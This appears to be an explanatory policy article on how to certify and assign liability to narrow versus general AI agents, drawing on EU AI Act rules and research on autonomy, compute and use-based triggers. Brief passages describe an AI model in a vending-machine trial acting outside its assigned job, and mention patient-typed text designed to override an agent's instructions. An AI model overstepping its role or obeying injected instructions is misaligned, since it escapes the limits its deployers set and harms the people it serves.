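# Certification and liability rules for narrow and general AI agents

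## What makes an agent narrow or general

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling other software, with limited human involvement. A program that works out which clinic appointment suits a patient, books it and cancels the old one is an agent, while a program that only lists the free appointments is not. Definitions vary. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, require independent action towards complex goals under limited human oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also require action across several domains. Read strictly, that requirement would exclude an agent that does one job, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves profile AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go.

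A narrow agent is restricted to a stated set of tasks, whatever its underlying model could do. A general agent is offered for an open-ended range of tasks that its user chooses. The two differ in scope, meaning the tasks, users, data, tools and conditions within which their makers intend them to operate. Because both kinds often run on the same model, regulators, insurers, courts and buyers have to ask whether they should treat them differently, and whether anyone can verify that an agent sold as narrow is narrow in use.

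### How a model becomes an agent

Most current agents start from a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and used to build many different agents. By itself, the model only turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, it describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

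An agent also needs a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Software called the harness runs the loop, and other software, called the scaffold, connects the model to tools and memory. For example, a patient might ask a clinic's agent to move a Thursday appointment to the following week. The model requests the current booking, and the harness sends that request to the calendar and returns the answer. The model then requests the free slots, asks the patient to choose one, and requests the new booking. The model produces only text, so other software handles all access to the calendar and can refuse a request.

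The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the remaining parts of an agent. Instructions are standing text in ordinary language that sets the agent's role and limits. Tools are functions the model can request, such as writing to a database or making a payment. Access controls determine what the agent may see, use or change.

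Access controls depend on credentials, the accounts or digital keys that identify an agent to other systems. A calendar will reject a deletion request from a read-only account, whatever text the model produced. Practice is still immature. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST's stated reason is the risk that comes with access to diverse data sets, tools and applications. In the meantime, IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity with somebody accountable for it, and that users never give an agent more access than they have themselves.

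### Two agents on one model

Two invented agents will serve as examples throughout. Both run on the same foundation model, and all the figures are illustrative.

| | Clinic booking agent | General office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation using it | A group of clinics with one shared calendar | A company with 1,000 staff |
| Users | Patients | Employees |
| Tasks | Book, move and cancel appointments | Whatever an employee asks for |
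| Tools | Read and write access to one calendar | Email, files, web browser, code execution |
| Data | Names, contact details, appointment times | Anything the employee's own account can open |
| Monthly volume | 50,000 requests | 50,000 requests, about 50 per employee |

The volumes match on purpose, so that any difference between the two comes from their scope and not from how busy they are.

The pair follows a pattern that Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026, when they consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Organisations gave broad agents to their own staff, who could review the output, and gave customers tightly scoped agents with strict guardrails. This arrangement was common among the firms consulted, but they were only a selection, so the consultation doesn't show how common it is elsewhere.

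A narrow agent can still cause harm. If one request in 1,000 goes wrong, the booking agent makes 50 wrong bookings a month, and IMDA notes that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health. At the same error rate, the office agent also makes 50 mistakes. Most would probably be trivial, but it could email a confidential contract to a customer, and a sent email, unlike a booking, can't be changed. An agent's domain matters as much as its breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car as less general than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, with tools, but they rate the car higher for its effect on the world because it acts physically in traffic and its actions are hard to undo.

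### Four places to set a limit

Four things could limit a clinic's booking agent to booking appointments: the model's capabilities, what the agent can access, its instructions, and the purpose for which its provider sells it.

The model's own ability is the hardest of these to change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality from 0 to 5. AlphaGo gets a 1 for mastering a single task, the Waymo car a 2 for handling a group of closely related tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 3 for working across different domains. These grades are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements. The booking agent has no single grade on this scale, because its model belongs at 3 or above and its permitted tasks belong at 1 or 2. Further training on booking conversations would not close that gap. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, 2026) argue that a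 general-purpose model remains general-purpose after such fine-tuning, because it still relies on the internal representation that lets it do many other things.

Reach is the set of systems that an agent can get into and what it can do once there. IMDA calls this the action-space and distinguishes reading from writing. An agent that can only read a calendar may leak appointments, but it cannot change them. An agent built on a broad model can still have a short reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of HubSpot's Breeze agents, which run on OpenAI models. Tool permissions and user roles mostly limit these agents to the customer's internal databases and organisational tools. The number of tools is a poor guide to reach, because a single tool that operates a computer and browser lets an agent do almost anything a person could do on the same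 computer.

Instructions are the easiest limits to write, but also the weakest. The provider can tell the agent to handle appointments and refuse everything else, but the model receives that rule as text, alongside whatever patients write. IMDA warns that limits set this way may be bypassed or "forgotten", and prefers access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool at all.

Giving a general model a narrow job does not make it behave like a narrow one, as trials at the AI company Anthropic show. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the company had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, stocking it, setting prices and trying to make a profit. Claude made bad decisions within the job, selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It also acted outside the job, proposing to deliver products in person in a blue blazer and red tie,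 and trying to contact the company's security team when it learned that it was a computer program. A second trial at Anthropic, with better models and oversight tools, went substantially better, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console. These trials are too few to estimate a failure rate for today's models.

The fourth limit, the agent's stated purpose, exists only in the provider's advertising, manuals and contracts. When Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents for their index, they considered what the agents could do in practice "regardless of how they are advertised". They included Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises for programming, because it can carry out general tasks by writing code, and left out GitHub Copilot because they considered it a coding-only tool. EU law gives the stated purpose far more weight.

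A limit in one of these places implies nothing about the other three, because each works through a different mechanism and often a different party controls it. Suppose somebody changes one thing at a time in the booking agent:

- Swap its credential for one that also opens patient records. Its reach grows, while the model, the instructions and the brochure stay as they were.
- Delete the instruction against medical advice. The agent may begin telling patients what dose to take, although its only tool is still a calendar. Advice needs no tool, only a reply.
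- Replace the model with next year's version. The agent's abilities change without an edit to anything else.
- Rewrite the brochure to promise a complete patient assistant. No software changes at all, though the buyer's expectations do, and perhaps the provider's legal position.

Access controls limit an agent more firmly than instructions do, but they apply only to its actions in other systems, not to what it says in conversation. An inspector who checks a booking agent's credential learns what it can do to the calendar but very little about what it might tell a patient. The inspector can read the agent's instructions to learn what it should do, but can't tell from them what its account would allow.

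### Narrow by construction, narrow by restriction

Some AI systems are narrow without anyone having to restrict them. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes the 2021 version of AlphaFold, which takes a protein's amino-acid sequence, together with sequences of related proteins, and outputs the three-dimensional coordinates of the protein's heavy atoms. It cannot accept a request to send an email. AlphaFold is not an agent, because it predicts and does not act, but agents can be narrow in the same way. Reid and colleagues point to chess engines and self-driving cars, which run their own loop but lack the general-purpose abilities of language models.

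Narrowness of this kind makes testing much easier. As Wang and colleagues explain, a task-specific system has a defined set of possible inputs and a clear objective, so evaluators can test it on held-back examples with known answers and expect another evaluator to get the same result. The booking agent has few actions, and a tester can check each calendar entry against what the patient asked for, but patients can type anything, including a question about chest pain, a complaint about a bill, or a paragraph copied from a website and designed to override the agent's instructions.

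Even if we classify systems by how they are built, whether one counts as narrow depends partly on which tasks the person asking has in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, as general-purpose AI because developers can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped ones. That breadth within molecular biology would worry someone concerned with biological misuse, but it would matter little to an insurer asking whether the system might email a customer list to a stranger.

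The typical narrow agent in 2026 is a general model with restrictions added. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The index excluded domain-specific agents, so this figure does not measure narrow agents directly. But 13 of the 30 were enterprise platforms, and businesses use several of these to build agents for particular jobs, which then run on the platform's models. The clinic's supplier would most likely build the booking agent the same way, since renting a general model is far cheaper than training one from scratch.

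Restrictions set by configuration are also easier to undo. AlphaFold's limits come from the network itself, so removing them would mean building a different network. The booking agent's limits are settings, and an administrator could remove one in an afternoon without telling the patients, the insurer or whoever tested the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat an agent's profile as changing with its tools and deployment, and they leave open the question of when one agent becomes a different agent.

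### Legal and insurance terms

The provider is the organisation that builds an agent and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the one that uses it in its own work. For the booking agent, a software firm is the provider and the clinic group is the deployer. A company that builds an agent for itself is both, as IMDA observes. Splitting the roles can also leave gaps in knowledge. Staufer and colleagues note that with platforms like HubSpot's, the company running the platform cannot foresee every use, and the business that configures the agent cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

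Certification is a third party's statement that a product met a standard when it was examined, so an agent's certification applies to the agent as it was at that time.

Suppose the booking agent moves a heart patient's appointment to the wrong month and the patient's condition worsens. To sue for negligence, the patient would have to show that the software firm or the clinic failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Whoever pays may then turn to an insurer. An exclusion is a policy term that removes a described kind of loss from the cover, while affirmative coverage is insurance that expressly covers AI losses.

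## Choosing the property that triggers stricter rules

A rule that is stricter for the office agent than for the clinic's booking agent has to specify a property that distinguishes them. Generality is the obvious candidate, but researchers and lawmakers have also proposed autonomy, the computing power behind the model, the job the agent does, and combinations of these. The choice affects which agents face stricter rules. A self-driving car does one job with nobody steering, so it would face them if the trigger were autonomy but not if it were generality.

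### The argument for lighter rules on narrow agents

The argument for lighter rules on narrow agents has four premises: testers can sample a narrow agent's inputs, its makers can foresee its failures, the losses it can cause have an upper limit, and lighter rules would steer developers towards building narrow agents.

Task-specific systems are easier to test than general-purpose models. As Wang and colleagues explain, evaluators of general-purpose models fall back on benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning, and those scores are often only weakly linked to performance on real tasks. The premise is only half true of the booking agent, which runs on a general-purpose model and lets patients type anything. Testers can sample the agent's actions instead of sentences, checking thousands each of bookings, moves and cancellations, the only actions the calendar accepts. But those checks don't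 cover what the agent tells patients.

Foreseeing an agent's failures depends more on knowing what kind they will be than on predicting their details. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) observes that a chess program may make moves nobody could predict but will only play chess. GPT-4, by contrast, learned to generate text and picked up abilities that its trainers had not predicted. One objection is that agents change after release. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent's risks often appear when somebody moves it to a new setting or gives it new tools, and that these risks may have little to do with its intended purpose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that the user chooses the goal but the agent chooses how to reach it, so an ordinary goal can still lead to an unexpected action. The clinic can answer that it only needs to know that some patients will get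 the wrong month, not which ones. It can also freeze the agent's tools and reassess it whenever a tool is added. This seems a good answer as long as somebody checks that the tools stay frozen.

The third premise is the weakest. An agent that can write to one calendar can damage only appointments, but that limit comes from the calendar, and a narrow system in a dangerous field may have no such limit. Todd Bailey, general counsel of Scale AI, made a related point to Canadian parliamentarians while speaking in a personal capacity. He called the focus on general-purpose technology "a little bit misguided", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, because small language models are better at targeted tasks and could cause some of the same harms, or worse ones. Legislators could respond by excluding a list of dangerous fields from the lighter rules. That would probably work, but they would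 be accepting that the field determines the size of the loss and that narrowness alone guarantees little.

The claim about steering developers comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who testified about a privacy and AI bill to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in February 2024 (*Evidence Number 108*, 2024). Rick Perkins, a member of the committee, asked whether the bill went too far in covering general-purpose systems, and mentioned a company in his district that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. Bengio said it did not, because general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if misused and their potential harms were the most uncertain. He added that requiring more oversight of them would encourage developers to create specialised systems, which is what most applications in business, science and medicine need anyway.

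Bengio made this prediction in a short oral answer and gave no evidence for it. The prediction also depends on what developers count as specialising. He described turning a large language model into something with knowledge of only some specific questions, which he said would make it "much more innocuous". The booking agent's supplier added instructions and a limited credential but did not remove any of the model's knowledge.

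Rules that reward narrowness might therefore lead developers to label models as narrow more often than to make them narrow. Wang and colleagues give a precedent from farming. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be as risky or riskier. The best response is to apply the lighter rules only to restrictions that a developer can demonstrate, although demonstrating them then becomes most of the practical difficulty.

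### Why a difference in kind may not make a good trigger

Wang and colleagues identify four features of general-purpose AI that call for a different policy response:

- **It is adaptable.** The same model can screen job applicants, draft legal documents and write children's stories, and these uses share few risks. A rule about the model can address only what they have in common, which tends to be technical facts such as its size.
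- **It is hard to evaluate.** Its performance depends on later fine-tuning and prompting, so a test of the model alone says little about any particular use.
- **It raises new legal questions.** These include copyright in its output, defamation, fraud with cloned voices, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Each has its own body of law and its own experts.
- **Many companies share in making it.** A firm that adapts a model changes the product itself, so a court can't easily separate the parts again to see who caused what.

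Wang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI is a poor target for stricter rules because of its generality, and that regulators should usually look at what a system does and the consequences.

Legislators who want to use generality anyway will find few definitions to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that existing definitions mostly describe what a model produces, and that few capture generality. Of these definitions, 27 were of "generative AI" and only eight were of "general-purpose AI". Researchers also disagree about the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts Morris and colleagues' division into narrow and general with the graded scale of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who criticised the two-way split. A graded scale is more realistic, but legislators would still have to choose the grade at which stricter rules begin.

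### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre's proposal would apply stricter rules to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, rather than relying on generality alone. He argues that these systems pose the most acute risks, and he wants the law to treat creating or operating one as "abnormally dangerous", a category that already covers activities such as transporting explosives. His aim is to stop companies from building AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at nearly everything. He is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, though he wrote the essay in his own name.

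The companies involved would face strict liability. It would also be joint and several, so an injured person could recover the whole loss from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre goes beyond ordinary negligence because fault is hard to trace when many companies contribute to a system that none of them fully understands. He also wants courts to be able to halt dangerous work before it causes harm.

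A developer could escape to ordinary fault-based liability through any of five safe harbours:

- The system is **weak**, meaning roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is **narrow**, with a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that its makers designed and trained it for.
- It is **passive**, with very little ability to act without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification".
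- It is **small**, using at most a tenth of the computing power at which Aguirre would ban systems outright.
- It is **guaranteed** to be safe, secure and controllable, through a proof or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

To claim one, the developer would normally write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and get it approved by a government agency or an auditor accredited by that agency. The only exception is a claim that the system is small, which would need just a credible estimate of computing power.

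Self-driving cars and limited personal assistants would keep their existing treatment, since each lacks one of the three properties. The booking agent is harder to classify. An auditor who looked only at the finished product would probably call it narrow because its tasks are few and fixed, but one who read the definition literally would refuse because nobody trained its model for those tasks. The definition also omits Aguirre's test for passive systems, which is whether a modest modification would remove the limit. For agents that are narrow by configuration, this is the most important test.

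Aguirre would later add regulation in tiers. A system strong in none of the three properties would face no requirements, and one strong in a single property might need a safety case, depending on its risk and use. A system strong in two would need registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits before release. One strong in all three would need government approval before training. He concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system, "even if narrow and passive, should probably go in a higher tier". That exception applies only to the tiers, so under the liability rules as written, the virology system could still claim two of the five safe harbours. He also acknowledges in another footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, which further weakens the scheme.

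The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill drafted for US states, covers models that can work in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, and that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without meaningful human control. The bill drops autonomy as a separate requirement. It also doesn't impose strict liability in Aguirre's sense, since a claimant would still have to show that the model was defective.

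The bill exempts any model "designed and deployed exclusively for a single, well-defined task" in a constrained environment. This does very little for narrow agents built on general-purpose models. The booking agent's model would not qualify, because its developer designed it for general use. The software firm and the clinic could both share liability for a defect in that model if their own conduct helped cause the harm.

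In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects to the whole approach. Leicht argues that liability holds a company responsible for harms but gives it no credit for the people its system has helped. Strict liability encourages safer design only when the developer can reduce the risk, and if nobody can predict what an autonomous agent will do, the developer may not release it. Aguirre would accept much of this. He hopes companies will hold back from building the most powerful systems until they can make them trustworthy. The two disagree mainly about how much society would lose by waiting.

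### Autonomy

Other researchers think legal rules should depend on how far an agent acts without its user. Smakman, Soder and colleagues proposed an autonomy scale for agents in a 2024 workshop paper, drawing on British law for self-driving cars. The longer version, Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), sets out five levels. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and the user carries most of the liability. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and liability shifts towards the developers. The brief is inconsistent about level 3, where the shift has begun in the summary but not in the later discussion.

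According to Interface, strict liability would not suit levels 1 to 3 but might suit level 5. It might also suit level 4, depending on built-in checks such as approval for transactions. Developers would then have a reason to prefer an agent that stops for approval. Interface adds that users should keep some responsibility at every level, because otherwise they might deploy a highly autonomous agent carelessly and expect somebody else to pay.

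The scale doesn't work well for agents that are both narrow and autonomous, because each level combines how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. A self-driving car belongs near the bottom for breadth and near the top for autonomy. So does the booking agent, which does one job but changes the calendar without asking the clinic's staff.

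Feng, McDonald and Zhang separate autonomy from ability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), they treat autonomy as a design decision, so a powerful model can run at any level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly grades the autonomy an organisation allows an agent, from tasks that people carry out by calling on agents to delegated authority across the organisation. Permission is easier to change than ability, and easier to check because it appears in settings and approval steps.

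Chen and Hua make an economic case for charging makers more for autonomy in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*. They model products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can cause ordinary accidents and also carry a small risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even when it discourages some research.

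A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an extra degree of autonomy adds $100 in expected accident costs and $50 in expected disaster costs. The maker would go bankrupt in a disaster, so it ignores the $50 and adds too much autonomy. If courts charge $150 for the accidents, the maker faces the full cost. But it still gains nothing from research that prevents only disasters, because its liability depends only on accidents. This fits Chen and Hua's other finding in the published version, that liability cannot achieve full efficiency when research targets extreme risk and that regulation limiting the risk can do better.

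The result weakens the case for lighter rules on narrow products, because the paper's leading example is a narrow product. But the result is theoretical, concerns semi-autonomous products, and does not compare narrow agents with general ones.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes a way to address extreme risks without classifying agents. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system caused a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. This rule would cover a dangerous narrow system and exempt a harmless general one, but it would apply only after somebody noticed a near miss and took it to court.

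### Measured agency

Interface acknowledges that autonomy is hard to measure because it depends on the tools, the interface and the user's role as well as the model. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency inside the model instead. They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without asking for guidance, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. They regard all three as separate from intelligence.

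The method relies on probes, which are simple statistical models that measure properties of a language model from its internal activity. Researchers would run the model through multi-step scenarios and train one probe to score a property such as persistence. A second probe would supply a direction, *v*, in which the internal activity moves as persistence rises. While the agent worked, software would replace the internal state *h* with *h* + α*v*, and adjust α until the first probe's score matched a target between −1 and 1. This would let an operator raise or lower persistence. Regulators could require tests before release, set limits for each industry or impose an absolute ceiling. Insurers could use the scores to set premiums.

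None of this exists yet for agency. Earlier researchers used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and wealth. Boddy and Joseph hypothesise that the technique will carry over to agency, but say it needs testing across domains and types of agent.

Even a perfect score would not account for the agent's tools. An extremely persistent agent that can only read a calendar is less worrying than a mildly persistent one with a company's bank login. The first of the three dimensions might also penalise good behaviour, since a booking agent that refuses to give medical advice however patients phrase the question could look rigid. The clinic's supplier, which rents its model from another company, probably could not run the probes without that company's help.

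### Training compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Regulators like it because they can verify it, apply it equally to every developer and act before anyone releases the model. Aguirre would ban systems above 10^27 operations in training, or above 10^20 per second in use, until countries agreed to lift the cap. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk.

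A compute threshold can miss capable systems. According to Aguirre, the protein-prediction system AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet he counts it as performing at human expert level. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training grows more efficient. He cites a finding that the compute needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models followed that trend, a result that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^24 in five years, and a limit set for today's models would miss it. Governments already disagree on the number, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* notes that the same model can count as a systemic risk in the EU and fall outside South Korea's category.

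Wang and colleagues would allow technical triggers such as compute thresholds only if rules about use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. A compute rule for the developers of the largest models might meet these conditions, but one meant to separate the booking agent from the office agent could not, because both run on the same model and would be treated the same. Gardhouse and colleagues add that rules aimed at large developers may miss highly capable agents from small companies.

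### Use

Basing stricter rules directly on the job has worked for self-driving vehicles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that regulators tend to require testing and certification before such vehicles can be used in a regulated activity. The same approach suits the booking agent, because its job is known before the first patient writes to it.

Classifying agents by use works poorly for the office agent because an employee might ask it to rank job applicants one day and plan a party the next. A regulator could classify it by the riskiest task an employee might foreseeably request, but then nearly every general agent would fall under the strictest rules, making generality the trigger in practice. Applying the hiring rules only when the agent works on hiring would be fairer, but the company would have to log and sort 50,000 requests a month to identify that work.

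Leicht expects use-based rules to accumulate as well. As AI reaches each field, that field's interest groups will ask for restrictions to prevent the harm they can see, while few people will lobby for benefits that are spread across every field. He would rather regulate the companies that build the models and the resources they need, but that would do little to help a clinic work out its own obligations.

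### Four hard cases

The differences are clearest in cases where an agent has some of the worrying properties and lacks others. Assume the following:

- The **self-driving car** drives on public roads without supervision.
- The **virology tool** answers questions at expert level, takes no actions, and comes from a small specialised model.
- The **weak personal assistant** attempts any everyday errand unattended, makes frequent mistakes, and runs on a small model.
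- The **coding agent** is sold only for programming, but it matches human experts, runs on one of the largest models, and can write and execute any program without approval.

Aguirre himself gives the verdicts on liability for the car and the assistant. The rest are inferences from each trigger's definition.

| Trigger | Self-driving car | Virology tool | Weak personal assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
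| Generality | Lighter | Lighter | Stricter | Lighter by label, stricter by ability |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence together (Aguirre's liability rule) | Lighter | Lighter | Lighter | Stricter |
| Autonomy, judged by who is in control | Stricter | Lighter | Stricter | Stricter |
| Measured agency | No answer, as the method is for language models | Probably lighter | Depends on its scores | Depends on its scores |
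| Training compute | Lighter | Lighter | Lighter | Stricter |
| Use | Stricter | Stricter | Lighter | Lighter |

A self-driving car would face stricter rules under some triggers but not others. This may matter less than it seems, because road safety law applies regardless of any AI statute. Aguirre also warns that driving is a narrow task in name only, since a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road.

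Aguirre treats a system's weakness as a reason for leniency, because a weak system can't do the things he fears most. Weakness does limit catastrophes, but it also makes ordinary errors more likely, such as an assistant paying the wrong person. Whether it should count in a developer's favour therefore depends on which of these harms the rule is meant to prevent.

None of these triggers covers both the virology tool and the coding agent. Only a rule about use covers the virology tool, and that rule misses the coding agent, because programming is an ordinary job and the danger comes from everything else a program can do. A legislature that wants to cover both needs at least two triggers. Use is a sensible first one, with a list of dangerous fields where even narrow agents face the stricter rules. The second could be what the agent can access and do without approval, which is close to Gardhouse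 and colleagues' recommendation that regulators look at an agent's tools, permissions and interfaces.

Autonomy alone would be a poor second trigger for the two example agents. Employees can review much of what the office agent produces, while the booking agent changes appointments without staff watching. A rule based only on human control could therefore treat the booking agent more strictly, even though the office agent can open confidential files and send them to anyone. Adding reach to the trigger corrects this because the booking agent's credential opens only one calendar. The booking agent would then get lighter treatment only while that credential stayed the same.

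## Classifying an agent under EU and US law

The EU's AI Act combines two of these triggers. It regulates AI models by capability, roughly measured by training compute, and the systems built on them mainly by use. Agents have no category of their own. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model (the Act's term for a model of significant generality), and the agent as a whole usually counts as an AI system. Both sets of rules therefore apply, often to different companies. The software firm that supplies the clinic would first check how the Act treats the model it rents, then classify its own booking agent.

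### The model

Under the Act, a model is general-purpose if it displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. This definition is imprecise, so the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models added a numerical indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

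A model trained with more than 10^23 operations is still not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, play chess or simulate the weather. This exception does not cover general-purpose models used in narrow agents, so the developer of the booking agent's model has put a general-purpose model on the market, however the clinic uses it. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

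The clinic's supplier could itself become a model provider by retraining the model heavily. The July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the compute used in the original training. If the model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would be 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text). If the model has 100 billion parameters, fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of booking conversations would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

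A stricter tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can contest the label. Developers in this tier must also evaluate and stress-test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold, and it notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it does. A model trained to work as an agent could therefore enter the stricter tier before its training reaches the threshold.

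### The system and its intended purpose

Because the two example agents share a model, they separate only when the provider asks what each one is for. Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. An agent becomes high-risk through that purpose in one of two ways:

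- **Regulated products.** The agent is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment under existing EU law.
- **Listed uses.** The agent's purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas such as employment, education and essential services.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation in May 2026. The guidelines interpret these rules but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They treat the list in Annex III as exhaustive, so a dangerous use missing from it does not count as high-risk under the annex until the Commission adds it.

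An agent's autonomy has little effect on whether it is classified as high-risk. The European Commission argues that human involvement does not change the purpose for which a provider sells a system. A hiring agent that ranks applicants remains high-risk even if a recruiter approves every ranking. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so a provider cannot use it to avoid that status.

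The other duties include managing risks, controlling data quality, keeping logs, and showing that the system is accurate and secure. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside certifier. The organisation using the agent has separate duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the agent.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then, those bodies had published one of the standards, on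 quality management.

The delay has left a dispute over agents already on sale. The Commission's draft exempts most high-risk systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changes significantly. BSA, a software industry association, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that this date should also move to December 2027. An office agent that went on sale in early 2027 would fall under the rules with the Commission's date, but with BSA's it would be exempt until its provider significantly changed its design.

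### The exemption for narrow procedural tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use appears in Annex III. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
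- It prepares material for an assessment that somebody else will make.

In the first condition, "narrow" describes the system's influence on a decision, not how many tasks it has. An agent that only ranks job applicants is as specialised as the booking agent, but it would fail the test. The European Commission gives an example from school admissions. Software that sorts applications by the grade a child is applying for performs a procedural task, but software that labels parts of an application "useful" or "less useful" has too much influence to qualify because it makes a value judgement.

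Under the same distinction, a small software update could end a product's exemption. The Commission would exempt a tool that writes job descriptions using tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen. It would withdraw the exemption if the tool chose the qualifications itself, since those affect who gets the job.

A system cannot be exempted if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, such as their health or their performance at work. This rules out most agents that judge individuals. The draft is also ambiguous about agents. One paragraph could deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, while an earlier one denies it only when the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The narrower reading fits the Commission's stated aim of stopping providers from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless.

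Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, which the European Commission encourages buyers to check. National authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### When a general purpose includes high-risk uses

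The office agent has no single purpose to check against Annex III. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission will treat such a system's purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider's instructions, contracts and marketing describe it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies particularly when the uses are feasible and foreseeable.

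A provider cannot exclude a use through its terms of service alone if its other materials promote that use. For example, a provider might prohibit using its agent for recruitment while its sales video shows the agent choosing between two applicants. The Commission expects any limit on use to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

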